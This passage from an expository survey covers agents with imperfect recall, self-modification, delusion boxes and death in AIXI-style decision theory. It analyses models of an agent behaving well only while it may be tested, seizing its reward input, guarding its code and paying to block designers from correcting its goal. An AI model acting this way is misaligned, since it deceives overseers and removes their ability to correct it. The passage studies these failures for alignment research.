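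They prove that a lone agent loses nothing by forgetting if the environment contains no chance events and the agent never faces the same decision twice without knowing it. The agent can then choose all its actions at the start and rely on that plan instead of remembering what it did. Forgetting can hurt the agent only if it forgets the outcomes of chance events or loses track of which step of its plan it has reached.

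An agent that loses track of its place in a task can fail almost every time. In one example, Lenny has to press L for the first half of $n$ rounds and R for the second half, but something resets his memory after every round. Any mistake ends the game, and he gets nothing. He would win every time if his memory worked. With the resets, a deterministic strategy always fails because it presses the same button every round. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds.

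Forgetting a random outcome usually does less harm. Dory sees a random one of $n$ symbols and must name it correctly twice to win, but she has forgotten it by the second time. She gets the first answer right and guesses the second, so she wins with probability $1/n$.

When there are no chance events, one can bound the ratio without finding the best policy. The ratio is at most 1 divided by the forgetful agent's highest possible probability of reaching the best outcome. A driver who cared only about getting home would drive on half the time and succeed one time in four, so his ratio could not exceed 4.

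Berker and colleagues also show that a better memory can leave everyone worse off when others are involved. In their example, an investment bot starts with a free trial, after which a client named Alice decides whether to invest. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it behaves well throughout because it might be caught cheating during the trial, so Alice invests. If it can remember, it would behave well during the trial and then take her money. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both lose the profits.

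Tests of AI systems in simulation rely on the same effect. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that tests an agent with probability 4/5 and, if it behaves well, tests it again with the same probability, up to two tests. An agent that behaves badly in a test gets 0 and is never released. Once released, it gets 1 for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly. The agent is never told whether it is in a test. An agent that forgets each test does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43 on average. An agent that remembers does best by behaving well until it can recall two tests, then behaving badly because it knows it is in the real world, which earns 6.76 on average. Memory raises the chance that the agent is released and then misbehaves from about 22% to 64%.

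### How hard the best policy is to find

For a lone agent with perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With imperfect recall, the problem is *NP-hard*, or at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that this remains true even when the agent faces only one kind of decision and no path through the problem has more than three steps. The payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, like $4p - 3p^2$, and any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem of this kind, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial.

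A plan that the agent would keep on reconsidering it at each decision is easier to find than the best policy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a computer can find such a plan in polynomial time under the causal method if moderate precision is enough, and under the evidential method if the number of actions at each decision is also limited. At very high precision, finding one appears to be hard under either method, though probably not as hard as finding the best policy.

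When an agent that forgets its choices faces an opponent, there may be no stable solution. In the 2024 paper's example, a footballer chooses a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice, and misses if the two differ. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper learns to jump there. If she tosses a coin both times, her choices differ half the time, and she would do better to settle on one side. Whatever strategies the two players use, at least one of them would do better by switching.

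The 2026 paper tested solution methods on 61 problems, some with millions of possible positions. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on 28% of them and on none of the large ones. Methods that search only for plans that survive reconsideration did much better. The most successful were versions of *regret matching*, a technique from computer poker. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the agent's current mix of actions, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. One version converged on 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy by a small step toward higher reward. The regret-matching version's policies also usually earned at least as much reward.

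In the reported cases where Gurobi had established the best payoff, the faster methods reached it too, but these were the small problems. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the faster methods settle on an arbitrarily bad policy. The methods had the full problem in advance, including exactly what the agent would forget, whereas an agent whose environment edits its memory usually has to guess what it will forget.

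### An environment that defeats every deterministic agent

The driver loses a quarter of his best payoff if he refuses to randomise. Orseau and Ring's third theorem describes an environment in which a deterministic agent loses everything. The environment controls the agent's memory and writes only two things into it: $o_0$, which carries a reward of 0, and $o_1$, which carries a reward of 1. It works as follows:

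1. After each of the first two steps, it writes $o_0$. It also makes its own record of the second action, $a_2$.
2. At every later step, it writes $o_0$ if the agent repeats $a_2$, and $o_1$ if the agent does anything else.

The agent chose $a_2$ when its memory contained $o_0$. At step 3 its memory contains $o_0$ again, so if the agent is deterministic, it chooses $a_2$ again, earns 0 and returns to the same memory. This continues forever, no matter how intelligent the agent is.

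An agent that picks uniformly from a set of actions $A$ sometimes differs from $a_2$ and earns 1. Orseau and Ring give its average reward as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, but their construction gives a different figure. The agent earns 1 whenever its action is *not* $a_2$, which happens with probability

$$\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

The two expressions are equal only if there are two actions. With ten actions, the random agent averages 0.9 rather than 0.1. The error doesn't affect the theorem, and correcting it makes the gap larger.

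Choosing uniformly isn't the best policy here either. Suppose an agent with $o_0$ in memory chooses "left" 99% of the time and "right" 1% of the time, and with $o_1$ in memory always chooses "right". Its second action, $a_2$, is almost certainly "left". It then repeats "left" for about 100 steps on average, until it randomly chooses "right" and receives $o_1$. Its one remaining bit of memory then lets it keep choosing "right" for a reward of 1 at every step. Allowing for the rare case in which $a_2$ was "right", its long-run average reward is about 0.995.

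The theorem sometimes gives an agent reason to randomise, but determinism is harmful here only because the agent keeps returning to exactly the same state. A trustworthy clock would also solve this problem, since a deterministic agent could then choose "left" at step 2 and "right" afterwards. If the agent does randomise, the randomness has to come from somewhere the environment can't reset. Most computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a stored starting value, called a seed. If the environment restores the seed along with the rest of the memory, the agent makes the same "random" choice every time and earns 0.

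### An agent that knows neither its past nor the time

Orseau and Ring then ask how an agent should act if it knows its environment can rewrite its memory in any way. Such an agent has only its present memory state $m$. It doesn't know what it has done, what it has seen or how many steps have passed.

They define the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward from the beginning, averaged over all the environments in a universal prior. This applies policy choice in advance to every environment that a program could produce. But they consider the definition uninformative because it doesn't specify how probable the agent's present memory is or which environment probably produced it.

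An agent that tries to work this out at the moment of acting runs into a regress. To evaluate an action, it must predict what it will do at the next step, when it will have a new memory and again not know its past. It will then have to consider every earlier state that could have led to that memory, including its present one, and predict its choice in each. Those choices depend on the same calculation. AIXI avoids the regress because it knows its past and only has to calculate forwards.

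Orseau and Ring begin with a simpler case, an agent that only watches. Let $w_q$ be the prior weight of environment $q$, and $\gamma_t$ a discount that gives later steps less weight, with total $\Gamma$. The probability of finding $m$ in memory at some unknown time is

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q \text{ writes } m \text{ at } t} \gamma_t.$$

Each environment contributes its weight multiplied by the discounted share of time during which it writes $m$. An environment that always writes $m$ contributes its full weight, and one that writes $m$ once contributes only a small part of it. The discount is necessary because equal weights on infinitely many steps would not add up to a finite total. Awkwardly, the discount also requires the agent to consider early times more probable than late ones.

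The same formula also works for Shangri-La. The heads and tails worlds have equal weight, and in both the agent remembers mountains after arriving, so each contributes the same amount to $\rho^*(m)$. Dividing either contribution by the total gives that world a probability of one half. This is the earlier repair to conditionalisation, with the universal prior as the agent's initial probabilities.

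When the agent also acts, the memory it finds may depend on what it has done. Orseau and Ring break the regress by treating every possible sequence of past actions as equally likely, whatever the agent's policy:

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\, \frac{\text{number of action sequences } a_{1:t} \text{ after which } q \text{ writes } m}{|A|^t}$$

In one example, the agent can choose 0 or 1 at each step and finds a string of $L$ ones in its memory. A "copycat" environment records the agent's actions, so it produces this memory only if the agent chose 1 every time. That is one of $2^L$ possible sequences, so the copycat contributes $w_{\text{copy}}\,2^{-L}\gamma_L/\Gamma$. A "print ones" environment adds a 1 at each step whatever the agent does, and contributes $w_{\text{ones}}\,\gamma_L/\Gamma$. If the two have equal weight and $L = 20$, the agent should consider "print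 ones" about a million times more probable.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about past actions. If the agent's policy is to choose 1 whenever its memory contains only ones or nothing, the copycat would have produced the same memory with certainty, and the string of ones would not favor either environment. The absent-minded driver would make the same error if he assumed that his past choices were coin tosses. He would put the probability of being at the first exit at $2/3$, but under the plan he is following it is $3/5$. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

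The driver's case also suggests a way to avoid the regress, which arises only when the agent tries to choose one action at a time without being able to see its history. The agent can compare whole policies instead. Each policy determines how often the agent will be in each memory state, so the agent can evaluate a policy using the frequencies it would produce. Orseau and Ring's definition of the best policy already does this, without using $\rho^*(m)$. But comparing whole policies is already NP-hard for small problems whose rules are known, and this agent would have to compare them across every environment in the universal prior.

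## When the environment rewrites the agent's code or goals

When the environment rewrites an agent's code, a different program chooses the actions that follow, whereas an agent with a false memory still runs the program that made its plans. The original agent can therefore respond to a rewrite only in advance, by predicting what its successor would do and deciding how much that future is worth. A rewrite can also change the agent's goals, so it isn't obvious whether to value that future by the original goals or the new ones.

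### The simpleton gambit

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) begins with an environment that can read the agent's code but not change it. The agent can change its own code, and in the paper's *simpleton gambit* the environment offers it a very large reward for turning itself into a program that always takes the same action.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future reward is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Accepting the gambit would leave it with only one action, but that action earns 1 per step, which is worth 10. The agent should accept, even though it will never make another decision, because its goal is reward and it will no longer need to make choices to get it.

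The Alignment Forum entry *Simpleton Gambit* points out that an agent does very badly if it accepts the offer by mistake. If the offer is false and the fixed action earns only 0.1 a step, the simpleton has a future worth 1 and can't change course. If $p$ is the probability that the offer is genuine, the agent should accept when $10p + (1-p) > 6$, or when $p$ is above about 56%.

A planner that assumes it will always choose its own actions gets a different answer. If the offer is false, it expects to lose one step and then go back to work, which gives a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. It therefore accepts whenever $p$ is above about 11%.

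### A value equation that includes the successor

In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the code as well. The agent proposes code for the next step along with its action, and the environment returns an observation together with the code $c$ that will run next. (The code is stored in the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside it runs the code.) The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

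$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h',\,c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h' = hao.$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's probability for each observation, $o''$ is the part of the observation other than the code, $w$ is the weight given to that time step, and $u$ is the agent's utility function, which scores histories.

This formula replaces AIXI's maximum over actions with $c(h')$, the action that code $c$ outputs after history $h'$. If $c$ is still the original code, it outputs the action it calculates to be best, whereas a simpleton outputs the same action every time. The agent's present utility function $u$ scores every step, even if the code has changed by then.

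### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau also gave the agent control of its own inputs. Every observation passes through a *delusion box*, which runs whatever program the agent gives it and passes the result to the agent. The box represents any shortcut that works by changing the agent's inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

A reward-seeking agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. An agent that earns $\bar r$ a step on average without the box will use the box if it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing. For an agent that earns 0.6, that is about 71%. The agent may use the box at a lower probability, because this threshold assumes that in a world without a box, trying to use one would earn nothing and not trying would earn the full reward of 1.

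A prediction-seeking agent sets the box to output something easy to predict. An agent whose goal is to see a certain sequence of observations sets the box to produce that sequence. Both agents then no longer observe the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using the delusion box. The agent writes the program that determines the box's outputs, so it can learn from them that it is in a world with a delusion box, but not which such world it is in. To learn that, it needs real observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent won't consistently use the box.

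Researchers often call such shortcuts *wireheading*. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classify the ways it can happen, using a spectrum of agents from the fully dualistic AIXI to increasingly embedded ones.

### The survival agent

Once a reward-seeking agent has set the box to 1, it can't earn any more, but it can lose everything if something replaces the code that controls the box. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original $c_0$ and 0 otherwise.

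Ring and Orseau argue that the reward-maximizing agent and the survival agent behave identically under certain conditions. The only program that can replace the agent is a simpleton that sets the box to report a reward of 0 forever. The agent still sees the true observation alongside the altered reward, so using the box doesn't blind it to threats. It also knows its environment fully. While its code is intact, it receives a reward of 1, because anything less would mean it wasn't acting optimally. Once the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

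The equivalence depends heavily on what the simpleton does with the box, because the reward-seeking agent protects its code only to keep the box at the right setting. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by being replaced and wouldn't resist. The survival agent would still resist.

In some environments, a survival agent stops exploring, even though unknown dangers could destroy it. Suppose it comes to believe that action 1 is harmless and that action 0 deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Action 1 already gives it the highest possible utility, so it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even starts to reveal a coming threat, the agent won't find out.

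When something can rewrite a prediction-seeking agent, the agent has to watch the world to avoid threats, but watching the world leads it to make wrong predictions. An agent that could satisfy its goal through the box might first hide, remove threats or negotiate so that it can use the box safely.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau show this with a simpler version that earns 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If its code is replaced by a program that receives only zeros, nothing surprises it again, so it needs intact code. But intact code doesn't guarantee surprises, so it also has to keep exploring. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general artificial intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. However, "as designed" only means that it seeks information about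 the real environment, which could include taking the laboratory apart if it would learn the most that way.

### Three ways to value a changed goal

An environment can also let an agent replace its goal with an easier one, without changing how the agent plans. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

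Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing the actions.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that its successor will choose the actions.

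In symbols, the value of an action that installs the utility function $u_{t+1}$ and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the expected value of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi} \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi} \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}
\end{aligned}$$

where the subscript on $V_t$ means that $u_t$ also scores all the later steps.

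Suppose the chess agent earns 0.5 per move under its present goal, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it installs the easy goal, its successor will score every move as perfect and play carelessly, earning only 0.1 per move under the present goal. The agent chooses its current move before the change takes effect, so a realistic agent values the change at 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.1) = 1.4.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of installing the easy goal | What it does |
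|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent wouldn't be safer if it predicted its successor's actions correctly, because it would still score them by the easy goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing the easy goal gives a hedonistic agent the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, though it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent has no wish to change its goal, but it might do so by accident or damage its own circuits, because it doesn't expect either to affect its later choices. Everitt and colleagues consider this typical of agents built on a dualistic picture of the world.

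### The theorem about realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good by its original goal. They assume that the agent's beliefs and utility function depend only on its ordinary actions and observations, not on which modifications it has made.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent adopts a successor that would choose a worse action than the original policy after some observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting this successor gives lower expected utility than keeping the original policy. This contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The next policy must therefore be as good as the original, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

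The theorem still allows the agent to modify itself. For example, it could rewrite its code to run faster, as long as the new program chooses actions equally well. The new program may also behave badly in situations that the agent's actions will never lead to. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification, because a rule for learning from experience is already part of the policy.

Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. An ignorant agent also has such a policy, so it may keep its goal, but it has no reason to. Everitt and colleagues' result covers *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent, so it holds however the agent chooses between equally good policies.

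The theorem doesn't protect the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent whose goal is reward won't rewrite that goal, but it may alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Given a delusion box, it will use the box to feed itself reward, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does, and then guard its code. The theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses and whose effects it knows in advance. If someone else installs the easy goal, a realistic agent can calculate how bad that would be, but it can't stop the change.

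The agent also has to know how well a possible successor would act. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that this is difficult. A consistent proof system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that uses one can't easily prove that a successor using the same system will be reliable. The agent may approve obviously bad changes if its rules for trusting successors are so strong that they become inconsistent, but rules that are too weak prevent it from approving obviously good ones.

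### How small errors grow

Real agents don't choose perfectly. One might expect an agent that is nearly optimal to choose successors that are nearly as good, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this can fail. They consider an agent whose plan at the start is worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the best plan. By step $t$, the future that its current policy offers may fall short of the future that its original policy would offer from there by as much as

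$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

on average. The second term is the most that any agent could lose.

Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The maximum value is then 10, and the agent's initial error is 1% of that. The possible loss is 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.4 at step 31, and it reaches the full 10 by step 45.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. At each step it hands over to a new program. The programs choose the right action, earning 1, for the first 44 steps and the wrong action, earning 0, forever after. At the first step, the agent values all the rewards available from step 45 onwards at only $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$, so its plan is within the permitted error of 0.1. But at step 45, choosing the wrong action forever loses the full 10. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself, and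 whose error was at most 0.1 at every decision, would still have to choose well at step 45. The self-modifying agent has by then handed over to a program whose error is far above 0.1.

Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With an initial error of 1% of the maximum, the agent can lose everything by step 8 if $\gamma = 0.5$, but not until step 460 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

In rare cases, the whole loss can come immediately. Suppose a warning light has a 1% chance of coming on in the first step. The agent could adopt a successor that does everything wrong after seeing the light, because the average loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee reasonable behaviour after an unusual event, such as a hardware fault.

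Mistakes about the world or the goal don't grow in this way. If the agent plans perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a step, it never loses more than 0.2 of the possible 10. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The loss from an incorrect discount factor doesn't grow with time either. In each case, the agent keeps choosing successors that are optimal by its own slightly mistaken standard, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires, so that standard doesn't change over time.

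How serious this is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about later steps, they lose at most 0.1 by their own measure. If they added the discount only to make planning easier, they could end up with an agent that works well for 44 steps and never again. Tětek and colleagues emphasise that this is the worst case and that most agents needn't decline so quickly. They also assume that no operator can correct the agent.

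### Experiments with potions and programs

These results assume that the agent knows what a modification will do. Miles's (2021) master's thesis, *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, studies agents that have to learn this. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, Miles's model lets each step change the agents as well as the state of the world. Each agent consists of sensors, actions and a "brain", which contains its learning rule, and the environment can add, remove or replace any of them. The model has no episodes, so nothing is reset.

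Miles first adapted the whisky task, in which drinking makes nine moves in ten random. In the original, the effect wore off when the agent reached the goal, but in his version it was permanent. Q-learning did badly because it had no way to tell what the whisky would do before drinking it. When Miles added coffee that undid the damage, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and stay away from the whisky, since the whisky hadn't affected what it had learned. When he added soap that erased the agent's table of learned values, Q-learning failed again, because the soap removed the information that would have taught the agent to avoid it.

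Miles's own algorithm, *just-copy-it*, lets a copy take the risk:

1. The agent learns normally by Q-learning but avoids anything that would modify it.
2. When it finds an untested modification, it makes a copy of itself that can't make further copies, and the copy takes the modification.
3. It waits while the copy acts, for 1,000 steps by default, and records the copy's rewards.
4. It deletes the copy and takes the modification itself only if the copy earned more than it had been earning.

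This agent usually avoided the whisky and learned to avoid the soap. In one run it drank the whisky because the copy happened to do better after drinking it. In other tests, it accepted a lower exploration rate and longer "legs" that moved it two squares at a time. But it consistently refused a camera that would have let it see several squares in every direction, because the camera added so many new situations to learn about that the copy couldn't learn to use it before the trial ended.

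In a task closer to real software, the agent sorted files on a simulated computer that also held three programs it could run. One gave it a more efficient sorting method, another removed all its sorting methods, and the third erased its learned values. A Q-learning agent that couldn't run the programs did reasonably well with the basic method, but one that could run them lost its ability to sort and earned nothing. Just-copy-it gained the more efficient method and avoided the two harmful programs.

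The comparison favours just-copy-it, because Miles gave it the ability to make copies and sensors that identify modifications. He argues that these wouldn't help plain Q-learning, which would create and delete copies at random. Q-learning was also the only standard method he tested, so the results don't show how others would do.

The algorithm can't detect harm that comes after the trial, such as the explosion of a bomb with a million-step fuse. A soap that erased the memory of every agent nearby would also make it fail. Because the algorithm evaluates a modification by the copy's rewards, it would presumably accept one that let the copy set its own reward. Miles's model rules this out by giving each agent a reward channel that nothing can alter.

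### Guarding against corruption and repair

Suppose that after each move there is a 10% chance that a fault permanently gives the chess agent the easy goal. A realistic agent's future is then worth

$$V = 0.5 + 0.9\,(0.9V + 0.1 \times 1), \qquad \text{so } V \approx 3.1,$$

instead of 5. If it could prevent the fault by spending some of its earnings on protection, it would pay up to about 0.19 a move, or 38% of what it earns.

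Now suppose there is no fault, but the designers realise they gave the agent the wrong goal. They wanted it to give beginners a close game, not to beat them. After each move there is a 10% chance that they will install the correct goal. The new program will seldom win, so it will earn only 0.1 a move as measured by the old goal. The numbers are the same as before, so the agent will give up just as much reward to stop its designers from changing its goal. Everitt and colleagues list this lack of corrigibility among the problems that realistic agents still have.

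A realistic agent may also remove useful parts of itself. If its designers intend its utility function to change as it learns what they want, the agent will judge those changes by its present utility function, see them as a loss, and prefer to modify itself so that they don't happen. Designers often make agents try random actions to discover better ones, but if the random actions lower expected utility, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

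The other two kinds of agent are easier to repair but also easier to corrupt. An ignorant agent doesn't expect the new goal to change how it acts, so it won't resist its designers or guard against the fault. A hedonistic agent will welcome a correction that makes its goal easier to satisfy and resist one that makes it harder.

One possible solution is to give a realistic agent a fixed goal that refers to its designers, such as "play the way they want, whatever that turns out to be". The agent then no longer counts a correction to its style of play as a loss. Suppose an update arrives and the agent can't tell whether it is genuine. Accepting earns 0.7 a move if the update is genuine and 0.1 if it is forged, while refusing earns 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The agent should accept if the update is more than 40% likely to be genuine, and it has a reason to find out before deciding. But it could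 also earn more by changing what the designers want. For example, if it persuaded them to be satisfied with any legal move, it would have its easy goal without changing its own code.

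## When the environment can destroy the agent

Destroying an agent, unlike rewriting it, leaves no successor whose choices the original can try to predict. To plan for destruction, the agent therefore needs only the chance of being destroyed and the value of a future in which it receives nothing more. Martin and colleagues argue that AIXI's mathematics already contains both, because its universal prior is a semimeasure.

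### Death as missing probability

After the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$, a semimeasure $\nu$ gives each next percept $e_t$ a probability, and these probabilities may sum to less than one. The shortfall is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues define the shortfall at step $t$ as the probability that the agent dies at that step. A policy chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. The definition doesn't rule out any pattern of danger, because for every possible sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure that has it.

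One could also describe death with ordinary probabilities that sum to one. When the agent dies, it enters a permanent *death state*, in which it receives the same percept forever, with a reward of 0. Suppose a robot surveying a cave receives a reward of 0.4 for every step it survives, and at each step there is a 0.2 chance that the roof falls and destroys it before it receives that reward.

| Step | Chance that the robot is still running | Expected reward if the missing probability is left out | Expected reward with a death state |
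|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256 | 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0 = 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.512 × 0.4 ≈ 0.205 | 0.512 × 0.4 + 0.488 × 0 ≈ 0.205 |

The columns agree at every step because leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as adding 0. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy therefore has the same value under both descriptions. An agent can avoid death without any variable that represents it, but it must also value death at exactly 0, whether or not its designers intended that.

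### Moving the zero

Suppose the robot is now in a safe part of the cave, where it can stay and receive a reward of 0.4 per step forever, or drive off a ledge and be destroyed at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 and driving off the ledge is worth 0, so the robot stays. If its designers lower every reward by 1, staying is worth −0.6/(1 − 0.9) = −6 and driving off the ledge is still worth 0, so the robot drives off.

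Lowering every reward is normally harmless. If the agent always receives another percept, subtracting $c$ from each reward takes the same total from every policy, and the best policy stays the best. If percepts can stop, the change takes $c$ only for the steps that the agent lives through:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} - c\,N,$$

where $N$ is the discounted number of steps the agent expects to survive. Staying has $N = 10$ and the ledge has $N = 0$. Lowering the rewards therefore works as a tax on survival, and raising them works as a subsidy. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still changes nothing, because 0 stays where it is.)

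Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment exactly avoids certain death whenever another action is worth more than 0. They also prove that such an agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available if every reward is negative.

An agent can prefer a dangerous action even when all its rewards are positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends with no percept, and so no reward. Rewards are weighted by a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If the designers subtract 0.8 from both rewards, the value of the safe policy falls to 0.2, but the value of the dangerous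 one falls only to 0.4, because an agent that follows it usually doesn't survive long enough to lose much from the subtraction. The agent prefers the dangerous policy whenever the designers subtract more than 0.5.

Designers can prevent this by giving death its own percept and shifting that percept's reward along with the others. In the cave, the ledge would then be worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the robot would stay.

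Martin and colleagues also suggest that this effect might stop an agent from improving itself to the point where people could no longer control it. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. Designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden act that triggers the shutdown, so a clever agent would have no such specification to search for loopholes. But they would have to give the agent a way to end itself that harms nobody else, which Martin and colleagues accept is a serious design problem.

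### What a survivor learns

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can learn only while it is alive. Any risky environment $\mu$ has a safe version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which scales up the probabilities of the percepts at each step until they sum to one. $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but with no chance of death. Each time AIXI survives a risk, its belief shifts towards $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, just as the delivery vehicle's belief shifted towards the safe hypothesis each time it survived route B.

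Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the actions it takes, whatever the true chance is. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include an environment identical to the true one except that it never kills the agent. AIXI's hypotheses do include it, but if an agent had a narrower set, its estimate might not tend to zero.

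Most agents in real danger will be destroyed before they can make this mistake. Suppose the cave robot initially considers the roof hypothesis about a million times more probable than its safe twin. Each step the robot survives multiplies those odds by 0.8, so after 63 steps it considers the twin more probable. But if the roof hypothesis is true, the robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 63 steps. Its beliefs were well calibrated when it entered the cave, and only an extraordinarily lucky robot ends up badly wrong. The theorem matters more where the risk per step is small or where someone runs many agents and keeps the survivors.

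The result also covers only the actions that AIXI takes. Suppose the tunnel is safe and a flooded shaft is certain death. A robot that stays in the tunnel gets no evidence about the shaft, so it may believe indefinitely that the shaft would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever but not necessarily that it is immortal. A robot loses its fear of a risk by taking it and surviving, so a robot that avoids a risk out of fear stays afraid of it.

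Surviving one danger could still make the robot more confident that it will survive another. If it survives a risky tunnel, the hypotheses "nothing in this cave is dangerous" and "the tunnel is safe but the shaft is deadly" become more likely by the same factor, since both predicted survival. Their relative probability stays as it was in the prior, and a universal prior gives more weight to the simpler hypothesis.

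### Death or ignorance

These results all depend on interpreting missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter point out that it could equally represent a gap in the agent's predictions. For example, one of AIXI's programs may stop printing because it is stuck in an endless loop, which needn't represent damage to the agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe missing probability more neutrally, as the chance that no observation arrives.

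If the gap is ignorance, the agent needs a rule for filling it. It could ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the rest, as in the safe twin. Or it could consider every probability distribution that assigns each event at least as much as the semimeasure does, and choose the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth and Hutter study this second rule, expressing it with a *Choquet integral*, a form of expected value for probabilities that don't add up to one.

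The rules disagree about the example with two actions, where the only possible rewards are 1 and 2:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 1.33 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, scaling up what remains | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

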